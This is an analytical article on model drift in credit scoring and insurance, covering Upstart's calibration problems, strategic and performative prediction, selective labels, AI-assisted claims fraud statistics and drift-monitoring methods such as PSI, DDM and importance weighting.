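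Upstart (2022) reported that defaults on its platform fell by about half during the stimulus. They returned to their earlier level, or went above it, after the stimulus ended in late 2021. Such a swing can mislead a model. Suppose a certain kind of borrower normally defaults at 10%, but at 5% while stimulus payments last. A model that learns equally from both periods predicts 7.5%. When the payments stop, it predicts a quarter too few defaults, although nothing on the borrower's application has changed. Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, maintained that its models had captured most of this cycle, though not perfectly.

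Outsiders could see signs of trouble early, because borrowers miss payments before they default. In March 2022, S&P Global reported that an analyst had downgraded Upstart's shares. Loans from 2021 that backed its securities seemed to be deteriorating faster than those from the three previous years. In August, Upstart disclosed that 12 of the quarterly batches of loans sold to investors since 2018 were beating their target return and that it expected five to fall short. Its annual filing confirmed that the loans investors had bought from 2021 to mid-2022 had underperformed.

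Upstart argued that its model still ranked borrowers well and that the economy had shifted all borrowers' risk together. Girouard (2022) presented evidence for this in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model*, which gives default rates for almost two million loans made from 2018 to 2021. Among borrowers with similar conventional credit scores, defaults rose steadily with Upstart's risk grade. This is consistent with the LendingClub loans, where old models still ranked borrowers well but underestimated the overall default rate. However, Girouard's table combines four years of loans, so good ranking in the earlier years could hide weaker ranking in 2021.

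Some investors thought instead that Upstart had moved too quickly into riskier borrowers in 2021 to keep growing after its stock-market listing. Girouard rejected this explanation. Riskier borrowers would not have disappointed investors if the model had priced their risk correctly, but it may have been less accurate for kinds of borrowers it had rarely seen. The published figures show that drift happened and that returns fell short at the same time, but they don't separate the possible effect of unfamiliar borrowers from that of the end of the stimulus, or show how much of the shortfall was due to drift.

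The cost of drift to Upstart is also hard to isolate. American Banker's *Upstart seeks more stable funding after 'unacceptable' revenue drop* reported revenue of $228 million for the second quarter of 2022, when the company had forecast about $300 million. Upstart lost $108.7 million that year. It mainly blamed banks and investors for cutting back funding over fears of a recession, and it also took losses on older loans it sold after interest rates rose. But Upstart conceded in its annual filing that rising defaults had made funders less sure of its models, so part of the funding shortage may have been an indirect effect of drift.

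Investors mostly lost part of their expected return, not their capital. In August 2022 the company calculated that someone who had invested equally in each quarter's loans since 2018 could still expect 9.8% a year before costs, above the target of about 8%. Someone who invested only in 2021 would have done much worse.

Upstart also wanted to change its model faster than its regulator could review the changes. It held a "no-action letter" from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which gave it special treatment under the law but required it to report significant model changes in advance. In April 2022 Upstart gave notice that it would add many new variables. The CFPB needed time to evaluate them, so Upstart asked to end the arrangement. The CFPB's order, quoted in Banking Dive, refers to "time-sensitive model changes" that a proper review would have made impossible. Waiting for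 the review would have kept the old model in use for longer, though the review cannot have caused the original problem, because the disappointing loans began in 2021.

In Upstart's *Q4 and Full Year 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Girouard described a backtest that applied the company's current methods for handling economic change to the earlier period. According to the backtest, these methods would have prevented 55% of the excess defaults and restored calibration 12 months sooner. By the company's own account, its predictions were therefore off for at least a year, and 45% of the excess defaults would have happened even with the new methods. The true benefit may be smaller, since engineers who design methods after a crisis already know what kind of crisis it was.

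### UK banks in the pandemic

In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning, and about 35% reported that their models were performing worse (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). Bholat and his colleagues thought this was probably because of the rise in unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which also forced banks to recalibrate traditional models. They concluded that the crisis had changed both the data reaching the models and the relationships in that data.

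Forbearance allows a borrower to pause or reduce payments. Someone who has lost a job may then appear up to date on payments in the bank's records, and a model that relies on recent missed payments will underestimate the risk. If the bank later trains a new model on those months, the data will contain too few defaults, so the new model would underestimate risk too.

The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) covers 26 banks, which held around 88% of UK bank assets. About nine of them reported a decline in model performance. Six insurers also replied, but the Bank left them out because it considered them too few to represent their sector.

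Drift is plausible here, but the survey can't confirm it. Banks graded the effect only as small or large, and the results do not include any model's predictions or errors. The Bank cautioned that the answers do not reveal how much the decline affected banks' finances. Also, by August 2020 nobody could know the 12-month default rate of loans made since the pandemic began, so the banks were presumably relying on early signs such as late payments. Nearly two-thirds of them did not report any harm to model performance.

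### A model that reacted too strongly

Three years after its calibration trouble, Upstart had the opposite problem. Its models now adjusted quickly to economic conditions, and when they detected signs of rising risk in the summer of 2025, they approved fewer applicants and charged higher rates. Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), from November, reports that its conversion rate, the share of applications that become loans, fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in one quarter. The company's own index of economic risk had risen in July and August and then dropped back. Girouard described the model as "maybe overreacting".

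For a given number of applications, that fall in conversion means about 14% fewer loans. Upstart's fee revenue was roughly 6% lower than it had expected. Loans for the quarter came to $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts had forecast, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025), and the shares fell 14.8%. The company still made a profit, and its total revenue was 71% higher than a year earlier.

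Paul Gu, its chief technology officer, attributed the model's behaviour partly to real volatility in the economy and partly to model design and sampling variance. Sampling variance is the random variation that appears when a firm estimates a rate from a limited number of loans. Suppose the true share of new borrowers who miss an early payment stays at 3%. In a sample of 1,000 loans, the standard error is

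√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) = 0.54 percentage points.

The observed share will therefore usually fall between 1.9% and 4.1%. A model that treats each monthly fluctuation as a real change will tighten and loosen its lending for no good reason. Averaging over more months reduces this noise but delays the response to a real downturn. Gu expected that changes to Upstart's calibration method would halve the unwanted monthly swings in its conversion rate.

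Nothing in this account suggests that outdated predictions caused the shortfall, so how sensitive Upstart had made its model is a better explanation. This is uncertain, though, because applications rose by more than 30% in the same quarter, and if the additional applicants were riskier, conversion would have fallen even with an unchanged model. Upstart also cited faster repayments, which lead the model to set higher rates because they reduce the interest lenders earn. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found the company's explanation confusing and out of line with the wider market.

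Girouard argued that overreacting is better than underreacting, because the model corrected itself. That is reasonable for investors, who were spared possible losses. But Upstart lost business, and some applicants paid more for a loan or didn't get one. Overreaction is also easier to notice. Upstart could see the fall in approvals within the quarter, whereas the losses on its 2021 loans took many months to emerge.

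### Disputed claim denials

Customers' accusations that an insurer used software to deny valid claims may reveal a serious fault, but they are not by themselves evidence of drift, because such denials can occur without any change in the conditions of use. The software may have been wrong from its first day because of a coding error or a badly chosen threshold. Managers may have set it to deny too much, or the insurer may have applied a harsh policy term correctly.

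Figures on appeals can also be misleading. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, 20 customers appeal, and reviewers overturn 18 of the denials. The 90% overturn rate describes only the customers who appealed, who probably had the strongest cases. The reviewers have shown that 1.8% of all the denials were wrong, and nobody has checked the other 980. Even if most of those were also wrong, that would not show when the errors began.

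To make a case for drift, an investigator would need to show that the error rate rose after an identifiable change, such as a new treatment that the system did not recognise as covered. Auditing samples of denials from before and after the change would test this, provided reviewers applied the rules in force when each denial was made. If 5% of the earlier denials and 20% of the later ones were wrong, and the software had stayed the same, drift would be a good explanation. If the rate was 20% in both periods, the fault predated the change. A rise that began on the day of a software update would suggest that the update caused it.

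### Why an agent's failure might stay out of sight

All four cases in the table concern models that estimate risk or set prices, so they don't show how often a bank's or insurer's language-model agent has failed because rules or customers changed. Such failures could be happening without becoming public, for reasons largely unrelated to the agents' reliability.

Direct Line and Upstart had to explain their errors because they were large enough to affect published results. Errors by an agent that handles small claims would rarely have that effect. In the earlier example, an agent with an outdated limit overpaid a food-spoilage claim by AUD 130. If it repeated the mistake 1,000 times, the insurer would lose AUD 130,000, too little to notice in a large company's annual accounts. Overpaid customers have little reason to complain, and underpaid customers may not know that the limit has gone up.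 If one does complain, the insurer can correct that payment without looking for others.

When staff check every rejection an AI agent proposes, as they do for Allianz's food-spoilage claims, they may correct a wrong refusal before the customer hears of it. The insurer then has no incident to report, even if the agent makes the same mistake every day. Staff are less likely to review an overpayment.

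Even when a firm finds the fault, it may not call it drift. If the agent used last year's claims manual, staff will probably load the new one and record a document error. If a supplier also updated the language model that month, the firm may be unable to tell which change caused the bad payments unless it kept both versions of the model and a log of what the agent retrieved.

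## How do fraudsters and the model's own decisions change the cases it sees?

Direct Line's prices went wrong because repairs became more expensive, and Upstart's forecasts went wrong because the stimulus ended. Those were outside events, but a frozen system can also help cause the drift that harms it. People who know or can guess its rule adjust their behaviour to it. Its decisions also affect how customers fare afterwards and determine which outcomes the firm learns.

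### Applicants who respond to the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between a decision-maker, such as a lender, and an applicant. The lender publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the applicant sees it and can change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to the applicant and rejection −1, so someone the rule would reject will change their features if that gets them accepted and costs less than 2. The lender aims to classify people correctly according to their original features.

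Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the creditworthy ones are those who would score at least 60 without trying to raise their scores. Each extra point costs an applicant the same amount, and anyone can afford to gain just under 20. With the cut-off at 60, everybody who starts above 40 gets a loan. The lender can correct this by raising the cut-off to 80, which only people who start above 60 can reach. *Strategic Classification* gives fast methods for finding nearly optimal rules when applicants' costs have a simple structure like this one, and proves that the problem is computationally hard for costs in general.

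*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that a stricter rule makes fully qualified people spend effort to get a result they already deserve. In the example, these are the applicants between 60 and 80, and the lender rejects any who don't make the effort.

Lenders often keep their scoring rules secret to prevent this kind of adjustment. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence, because details leak and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. Secrecy can even make the lender's decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that small errors in applicants' beliefs about the rule can cause large errors for a firm that assumed they would respond to the real one. If the cut-off is 80 but applicants believe it is 78, those who start between 60 and 78 stop at 78, and those between 78 and 80 do nothing. The lender then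 rejects every creditworthy applicant below 80.

### Gaming, improvement and fraud

The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. Hardt and colleagues note that parents could then fill the attic with unread books, which would raise the child's score without improving the child's prospects. They call this *gaming*, the use of methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules to gain an unintended advantage. Forging a payslip is fraud, but the forger weighs the drawbacks against the benefits in a similar way.

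Some people respond to a rule by actually improving. A borrower who pays off debts to qualify for a loan, for example, may become a safer borrower. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes improvement from manipulation by which probabilities change. Improvement causes only population shift, while manipulation also causes concept drift.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants with low debts, who default at 2%, and 1,000 with high debts, who default at 10%. Then 300 of the high-debt applicants start to show low debts on their applications. If they have paid off their debts and now default at 2%, a frozen model's 2% forecast for the low-debt group is still right. If their debts only look smaller, they still default at 10%, and the group's default rate rises to (20 + 30) / 1,300 = 3.8%. The applications look the same either way, so the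 lender can't tell which has happened until the loans mature.

Fraudsters have the strongest reason to adapt. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives fraud detection as an example of a system whose use changes the cases it has to judge. A detector that catches 80% of one kind of fraud and 20% of another will catch 62 of every 100 frauds if 70 are of the first kind. If fraudsters switch to the second kind until only 30 are of the first, it will catch 38. The detector still catches the same share of each kind, but the insurer may misread the drop in detections as a drop in fraud.

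Tests on historical data can easily miss this effect. In Ozechi's test of a frozen detector on old payments, for example, the fraudsters had never faced that detector, so they could not have adapted to it. Such a test can show how a model copes with general changes in fraud, but not how quickly fraudsters would learn to avoid that model.

### AI-made evidence in claims and applications

Tools that generate or edit images and documents make false evidence cheaper to produce. In the scoring example, halving the cost of each point would let applicants gain almost 40 points instead of 20, even if the rule and the applicants' honesty stayed the same.

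Photos of damage become less informative to an insurer as they get easier to fake. Suppose that 5% of claims are false, and that a convincing photo comes with 90% of genuine claims but only 5% of false ones. Among claims with a convincing photo, 0.3% are false. If new tools let half of the false claims include a convincing photo, that share rises to 2.8%, even though the number of false claims hasn't changed. A system frozen before the change would still give the photos the same weight.

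Aviva (2026) describes a growing number of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance. Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* (2026) mentions a designer watch that was made to look damaged with an AI filter, though its other examples include ordinary photo editing and pictures copied from the internet. Neither insurer gives a number or value for AI-made evidence. For wider figures, Insurance Journal's *Insurance Fraud in UK Topped £1B in 2024* (2025) reports totals from the Association of British Insurers, and *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026) presents a survey by Verisk, which sells data and software to insurers. For lending, The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank reports itself to police over possible $1 billion mortgage fraud* covers a large Australian case.

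| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Aviva | More than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025 | Detections of all claims fraud |
| Aviva | More than 105,000 fraudulent applications in 2025 | Detections of all application fraud |
| Admiral | £86.8 million of fraudulent claims in 2025, up from £50.9 million | Detections of all claims fraud |
| Insurance Journal | At least 98,400 claims worth £1.16 billion across the UK in 2024 | Detections of all claims fraud |
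| Verisk | One in three consumers would consider digitally altering a claim image or document | Stated willingness |
| The Nightly | A$1 billion of possible mortgage fraud, some with documents believed to be AI-made | Suspected loans |

None of these figures measures attempts or losses. A count of attempts would include the fakes that nobody noticed, and losses would include only money that the firm paid out and did not get back. An insurer that rejects a false claim in time pays nothing on it. A borrower who used a forged payslip may still keep up the repayments, so A$1 billion of suspect loans is not a loss of A$1 billion. *AUSTRAC uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud, FBAA calls for industry unity* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australia's financial-crime agency has flagged hundreds of millions in suspected fraudulent home loans, and that total does not measure losses either.

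Detected fraud can also rise because an insurer gets better at finding it. Admiral attributes its 71% increase partly to improved methods. If its customers had made £200 million of fraudulent claims in both years, a rise in the share detected from 25% to 43% would explain the whole increase. Aviva's total includes the Direct Line brands for the first time, so it can't be compared directly with Aviva's earlier totals.

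Reports can attribute too much of this fraud to AI. Aviva's total of more than £230 million covers every kind of suspected claims fraud, including staged collisions and inflated repair bills. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, wrongly presents the whole amount as the result of AI tools. In the Commonwealth Bank case, Information Age reports that neither the bank nor the authorities have disclosed how anyone may have used AI. The case came to light after two whistleblowers accused a mortgage broker and one of the bank's own lenders of forging income statements, so it is weak evidence that AI-made documents deceived an automated check.

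### When a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts, even if every customer is honest. If a bank predicts that a borrower is risky and charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions *performative*. Models are ordinarily trained as if the data came from one fixed distribution, but in their framework each model, with parameters θ, produces its own distribution of features and outcomes, D(θ).

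Suppose the true default rate in some group of borrowers is

6% + 0.4 × the predicted rate,

because the lender charges more when it predicts more defaults. If it predicts 6%, then 8.4% default. It retrains on those outcomes, predicts 8.4%, raises its interest rates, and 9.36% default. Further retraining gives predictions of 9.36%, 9.74% and so on towards 10%, where the prediction comes true, since 6% + 0.4 × 10% = 10%. A model frozen at 6% would stay 2.4 points too low every year. The lender might blame the economy for defaults that its own pricing helped to cause.

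The prediction of 10% is an example of a *performatively stable* model: no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. Retraining on those data therefore returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues write each round of retraining as

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θₜ),

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of prediction error. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

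ε < γ / β.

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, so each round has one best answer. β limits how quickly the loss's slope changes with the data or the parameters. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the lending example, squared error gives γ = β = 2, and ε is 0.4, so each round removes 60% of the remaining distance.

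Retraining can fail when people react more strongly. If each predicted percentage point added 1.2 points of defaults, the predictions would go from 6% to 13.2% to 21.8% and keep climbing. Predictions can also swing back and forth. An insurer might investigate one type of claim heavily until fraudsters abandon it, then retrain on data that no longer contains that fraud and stop investigating. The fraudsters would then come back. *Performative Prediction* includes a simple mathematical example in which the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

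Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using real credit records for 18,357 people. They let the simulated applicants adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, while their chance of default stayed the same. When applicants could adjust only a little, the model stopped changing after a few rounds of retraining, but when they could adjust a lot, it kept changing. The experiment assumed how applicants would respond, so it doesn't show how strongly actual borrowers react.

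A stable model is not necessarily the best one. In the interest-rate example, the average squared error at the stable point is 0.090. A model that predicted no defaults would have an error of only 0.060, because its cheap loans would bring the default rate down to 6%. The lender would lose money at those prices, so the example shows only that there can be more defaults than necessary even when predictions are accurate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and best models are close together when the model affects the data only weakly.

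Their theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which would not hold in a recession. A lender that waits 12 months for each set of defaults would need more than three years to retrain three times, and the stable point may have moved by then. More recent work relaxes the limit on how strongly people can react. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continually updated models reaches stability however the population responds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes stable mixtures, in which the firm draws a model at random from a set. Two identical applicants could then get different answers, which a lender might find hard to defend.

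### Outcomes the lender never sees

A lender learns whether a borrower defaults only if it makes the loan. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this *selective labels problem* as a missing data problem in which a selection process determines which outcomes are missing. With a frozen model, outcomes for the same kinds of applicants can stay missing for years.

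A hypothetical lender earns $500 on each loan repaid and loses $6,000 on each default. It breaks even at a default rate of 500 / 6,500 = 7.7%, so it rejects anyone with a higher predicted risk. Of its 10,000 applicants a year, 2,000 live in a town where the main factory has closed. They defaulted at 15% when the lender built its model, and everyone else defaulted at 3%. Two years later, new employers have arrived, and applicants from the town would default at 4%.

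| | Applicants a year | Model's prediction | True default rate now | What the lender's data show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town | 2,000 | 15% | 4% | No loans, so no defaults |
| Everywhere else | 8,000 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The model is perfectly calibrated on the loans the lender holds. If the application form doesn't record the town's recovery, the town's applications also look the same as before. But each loan to the town would now earn 0.96 × $500 − 0.04 × $6,000 = $240 on average, so the lender forgoes $480,000 a year, and 1,920 people who would have repaid can't borrow from it.

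Retraining on approved loans wouldn't help, because none of them are from the town. It can also make matters worse, as Valdrighi and colleagues prove with a deliberately simple model. Everyone in their example repays, but the model has a single parameter, which raises one kind of applicant's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. If the lender starts by approving only the first kind, a tenth of the population, all of its loans are repaid. Retraining then pushes the parameter as high as it can go, which gives the other nine-tenths the lowest possible scores. Training on everyone's outcomes would have brought the parameter to zero, and freezing the model would at least have kept the error from growing.

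*Reject inference* fills in the missing outcomes with estimates. The method in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) repeatedly draws random samples of rejected applicants, predicts whether each would have defaulted, and adds the most confident predictions to the training data. It uses a different kind of model for these predictions than for the final scorecard, to reduce the risk of reinforcing the scorecard's bias. Reject inference costs little because the lender makes no additional loans, but it adds no new facts about the rejected applicants. If the lender applied the old 15% rate to the town, it would label 300 of the 2,000 applicants as defaulters, when only 80 would default. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) found little empirical evidence on the value of such methods, because a proper test requires real outcomes for people the lender would normally reject.

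Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious method. For each rejected applicant, the lender supplies a range for the probability of repayment instead of a single estimate, then trains the model against a worst-case loss within those ranges. They prove a limit on how far each retrained model can be from the one that complete data would have given. The limit is tighter when the lender rejects fewer people or can narrow the ranges. In their lending simulations, the method came close to retraining with every outcome known. But a lender that knew nothing about the town's recovery could justify only a very wide range.

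A lender can learn whether rejected applicants would repay by approving some of them at random. If it approved 100 of the town's applicants each year, it would expect 15 defaults if nothing had changed and 4 after the recovery. Four defaults would be good evidence that the town had improved, but not yet that lending there was profitable, because the 95% interval for the default rate would run from about 1% to 10% and include the break-even rate. With 300 loans and 12 defaults, the upper end would fall to about 7%. If the town had not recovered, those 300 loans would lose $142,500 on average, and about 45 borrowers would have defaulted on loans that the lender expected to go badly. Smaller loans would limit the harm, but they may be easier to repay, so the results might not carry over to larger ones.

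Insurers have a similar problem with fraud, since they usually confirm it only in claims they investigate. If they record all other claims as genuine, the training data contain wrong outcomes as well as missing ones. Insurers can estimate how much fraud they miss by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, its model flags 2,000, and investigators also check a random 500 of the other 98,000. If they find five frauds, the best estimate is 980 frauds among the unflagged claims, with a 95% interval of roughly 300 to 2,300. At £200 per claim, the check costs £100,000, and it delays payment to about 495 customers who did nothing wrong. The estimate will be too low if investigators fail to recognise convincing fakes.

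## How do firms detect drift in a scoring model?

Investigating randomly chosen claims and approving randomly chosen applicants costs money, so firms usually start with data they already hold. Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring* (2024), a policy for UK lenders, includes worked examples on stability (whether the applicants have changed), discrimination and accuracy. A lender can check only stability until loan outcomes are known.

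### Comparing new applicants with old ones

Lenders usually check stability with the population stability index (PSI). They divide a score or feature into bands and compare the share of current applicants in each band with the share in a reference population, normally taken from the data used to build the model.

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e), summed over the bands.

In the thin-file example, thin-file borrowers go from 20% of the total to 40% and everyone else from 80% to 60%, so

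PSI = 0.20 × ln(0.40 / 0.20) − 0.20 × ln(0.60 / 0.80) = 0.139 + 0.058 ≈ 0.20.

If the thin-file default rate instead rises from 8% to 14%, the shares do not change, so the PSI is exactly 0 even though the model's forecasts are now wrong. In the previous case, the PSI changed although the forecasts were still right.

Lenders usually treat a PSI below 0.10 as no real change, 0.10 to 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and anything higher as a sign that they may need to rebuild the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these limits to a 1994 book by E. M. Lewis, which did not tie them to a sample size or a defined amount of change. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that banks use these limits without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real shifts.

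A small sample can produce a high PSI even when the population hasn't changed. In that case, the PSI multiplied by the number of applicants, n, roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands. With ten bands, the average PSI is then about 9 / n, which is 0.18 for 50 applicants and 0.00009 for 100,000. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, 24% of samples of 50 from an unchanged population had a PSI above 0.25. When the true PSI was 0.10, 55% of samples of 50 exceeded 0.25, compared with 0.03% of samples of 500.

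Ordinary significance tests have a different weakness, which is that they flag trivial changes when the sample is large enough. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 100,000 customers among whom the share of men goes from 50% to 50.5%. A KS test comparing the old and new distributions rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, even though the PSI is only 0.0001.

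Potgieter and colleagues suggest that a lender choose the largest change it can tolerate in any band, such as five percentage points, and then test the data for a larger one. du Pisanie and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. For the thin-file borrowers, the overlap is 20% + 60% = 80%, so a fifth of the population has moved. That is easier to explain to a manager than a PSI of 0.20, but like PSI, the overlap ignores changes in the default rate.

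A lender that checks only the score can miss large changes in the features. In a simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, applicants had fewer credit enquiries, which made them look safer, but more cards from other providers, which made them look riskier. These effects nearly cancelled, so the PSI was only 0.02 for bands of predicted risk, although it was 0.20 for the number of cards. In another simulation, moving about 5% of customers between bands on each of six features raised the average default probability from 9.9% to 10.7%, but none of the features had a PSI above 0.03.

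A feature can also set off an alarm when nobody's risk has changed. If a band has no customers in the reference data and a few in the new data, the formula divides by zero and the PSI is infinite. A new lender might also check everyone's credit file for a marketing campaign, which adds an enquiry to every record. The PSI alone doesn't show whether the applicants changed or only the way they were measured.

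### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Once loans mature, the lender can calculate the Gini and KS, and compare predicted with actual defaults in each risk band. The table applies these checks to the thin-file example. The Gini and KS are equal here because the model gives only two scores.

| Check | At approval | More thin-file borrowers | Riskier thin-file borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
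| KS and Gini | 31% | 34% | 46% |
| Thin-file default rate minus forecast | 0 | 0 | 6 points |

Only the comparison by band reveals the error and shows which borrowers it affects. Among 1,000 matured loans, the model forecasts 16 defaults from the 200 thin-file borrowers and 16 from everyone else. After the rise in risk, 28 of the thin-file borrowers default, which is 3.1 standard errors above the forecast for that band. Total defaults are 44 against a forecast of 32, which is only 2.2 standard errors too high.

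Even this check is weak when the portfolio is small. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a firm that takes on 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% and so expects five defaults. If the model is right, the firm will see between one and nine defaults about 97% of the time. If the true rate has doubled to 10%, it will still see nine or fewer 45% of the time.

Lenders can wait a long time to learn whether a score's forecasts were right. FICO scores, which are widely used in the United States, rank consumers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on their debts within 24 months, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a manual chapter from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator. A lender that waits the full 24 months is checking forecasts behind decisions it made two years earlier.

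Lenders can shorten the wait for default data by tracking early arrears. Suppose 2% of thin-file borrowers used to be 30 days behind after three months, and 8% defaulted within the year. If 3.5% are now behind at three months, the same ratio points to a default rate of 14%. This estimate is noisier than one based on actual defaults. Among 1,000 thin-file borrowers, 35 late payers instead of 20 would be hard to attribute to chance, but among 200, seven instead of four could plausibly be chance. The ratio of early arrears to defaults can also change, for example when lenders grant forbearance, as they did in the pandemic.

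Payment companies have quicker signals. Stripe uses customer disputes and card authentication results as early signs that a fraud model is getting worse, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. Outcome checks still cover only the loans a lender made or the claims an insurer investigated, so they have the gaps described earlier.

### Updating the check after every case

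A firm that receives outcomes steadily can use a sequential detector, which updates the evidence for drift after each case, instead of waiting for a quarterly report. A well-known example is the drift detection method (DDM), which tracks how often a classifier is wrong.

1. After each outcome, update the error rate p over all n cases so far, and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p) / n).
2. Keep the values of p and s from the point at which p + s was lowest. Call them p_min and s_min.
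3. When p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min, issue a warning and start storing new cases.
4. When p + s reaches p_min + 3 × s_min, declare drift, train a new model on the stored cases and start counting again.

If a fraud classifier has misclassified 2% of 10,000 cases, s is 0.14 percentage points, so the warning level is 2.28% and the drift level is 2.42%. If the error rate on new cases then doubles to 4%, DDM will typically warn after about 750 of them and declare drift after about 1,640. DDM reacts more slowly after a longer good record, because each new error moves the average less. After 100,000 cases at 2%, it would need about 4,600 new ones to declare drift. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) addresses this by keeping a window of recent results and testing different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. When the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly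 explain, it discards the older part.

Neither method solves the problem of delayed outcomes. The *Label-Free* study considers DDM and ADWIN unusable in their original form when outcomes take months. In card fraud, customers report some frauds within days, but the firm must wait longer before it can assume that the remaining payments were legitimate. A detector that counted outcomes as they arrived would therefore start with too high a proportion of frauds.

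*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025) applies statistical process control, a traditional way of monitoring factory output, to detect drift before the outcomes a model predicts are known. Tan, Shih and Yang, who work at American Express, designed the method for periodic checks on very large datasets, where false alarms are hard to control. In their simulations, it detected drift more often than earlier methods with the same limits on computation.

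### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

PSI compares one feature at a time, so it can miss a change in how features combine. For example, the shares of young applicants and of large loans might both stay the same while young applicants start asking for the large loans. A firm can look for such changes by training a classifier to tell old cases from new, as in Wang's KS diagnosis. If the classifier does no better than guessing on cases held back from training, it has found no difference.

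Ozechi ran this test on the card payments from the frozen-detector experiment. The classifier distinguished training-period payments from later ones with 68% to 70% accuracy, so the population had clearly changed. Ozechi then gave the classifier the fraud labels as well. If the relationship between the features and fraud had changed, the labels should have helped the classifier tell the periods apart. They made no significant difference in any window, and Ozechi concluded that the data showed no detectable concept drift.

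For rare outcomes, however, adding labels is a weak test. In the thin-file example, with equal numbers of old and new borrowers, the best possible classifier correctly identifies 60% of them as old or new after the change in mix. After the rise in thin-file risk, it gets 50% right from the features alone and only 50.6% when it also uses who defaulted, even though the lender now underestimates the risk of a fifth of its borrowers by almost half. In Ozechi's comparison runs with shuffled data, the labels changed accuracy by up to 0.5 points on average. This test could therefore have missed a serious change in fraud risk, although the steady AUC of Ozechi's Random Forest is separate evidence against such a change.

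### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

Other methods try to estimate a model's current performance directly. Confidence-based estimation does this from the model's own probabilities. If a fraud detector flags 100 claims with an average fraud probability of 60%, the method estimates that 60 of them are fraudulent, which gives a precision of 60%.

Importance weighting reweights old cases with known outcomes to match the new population, as in Wang's diagnosis. When the thin-file share doubles, each old thin-file loan counts 0.40 / 0.20 = 2 times and every other loan 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 times. The estimated default rate is then

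0.20 × 2 × 8% + 0.80 × 0.75 × 2% = 4.4%,

which is correct. But if the mix stays the same and thin-file borrowers become riskier, every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 3.2% while the true rate rises to 4.4%.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that confidence-based estimation assumes P(Y|X) has not changed, which fails under concept drift. The method depends on the model's probabilities still being calibrated. If fraud falls to 30% among claims with a predicted probability of 60%, the method still estimates 60%. Solozobov points out that such methods therefore tend to overestimate performance during concept drift, when the firm most needs an accurate figure.

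Firms can also compare models with each other. The payments company Adyen runs some models in the background, without acting on their decisions, and watches for divergence from the live one. If a background model was trained on newer outcomes, differences between the two might reveal drift. But two models trained on the same old loans would both keep giving thin-file borrowers an 8% risk even if their actual risk had changed, so agreement between them wouldn't show that the live model was still accurate.

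### Eleven years of LendingClub loans

The *Label-Free* study tested several of these checks on 1.37 million LendingClub loans made from 2008 to 2018. It trained a logistic regression on the 2008 loans, froze it, and used four monitors to compare each later year with 2008. One monitor tracked the PSI of the score and another the PSI of the features, each raising an alarm above 0.25. The other two measured how uncertain the predictions were and how far the distribution of the model's confidence had shifted.

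| Year | Default rate | Score PSI | Feature PSI | Monitors in alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 13% | 0.014 | 0.506 | 2 of 4 |
| 2011 | 15% | 0.243 | 1.402 | 3 of 4 |
| 2012 | 16% | 0.489 | 1.647 | 4 of 4 |
| 2013 | 16% | 1.029 | 1.890 | 4 of 4 |
| 2017 | 27% | 0.817 | 1.683 | 4 of 4 |
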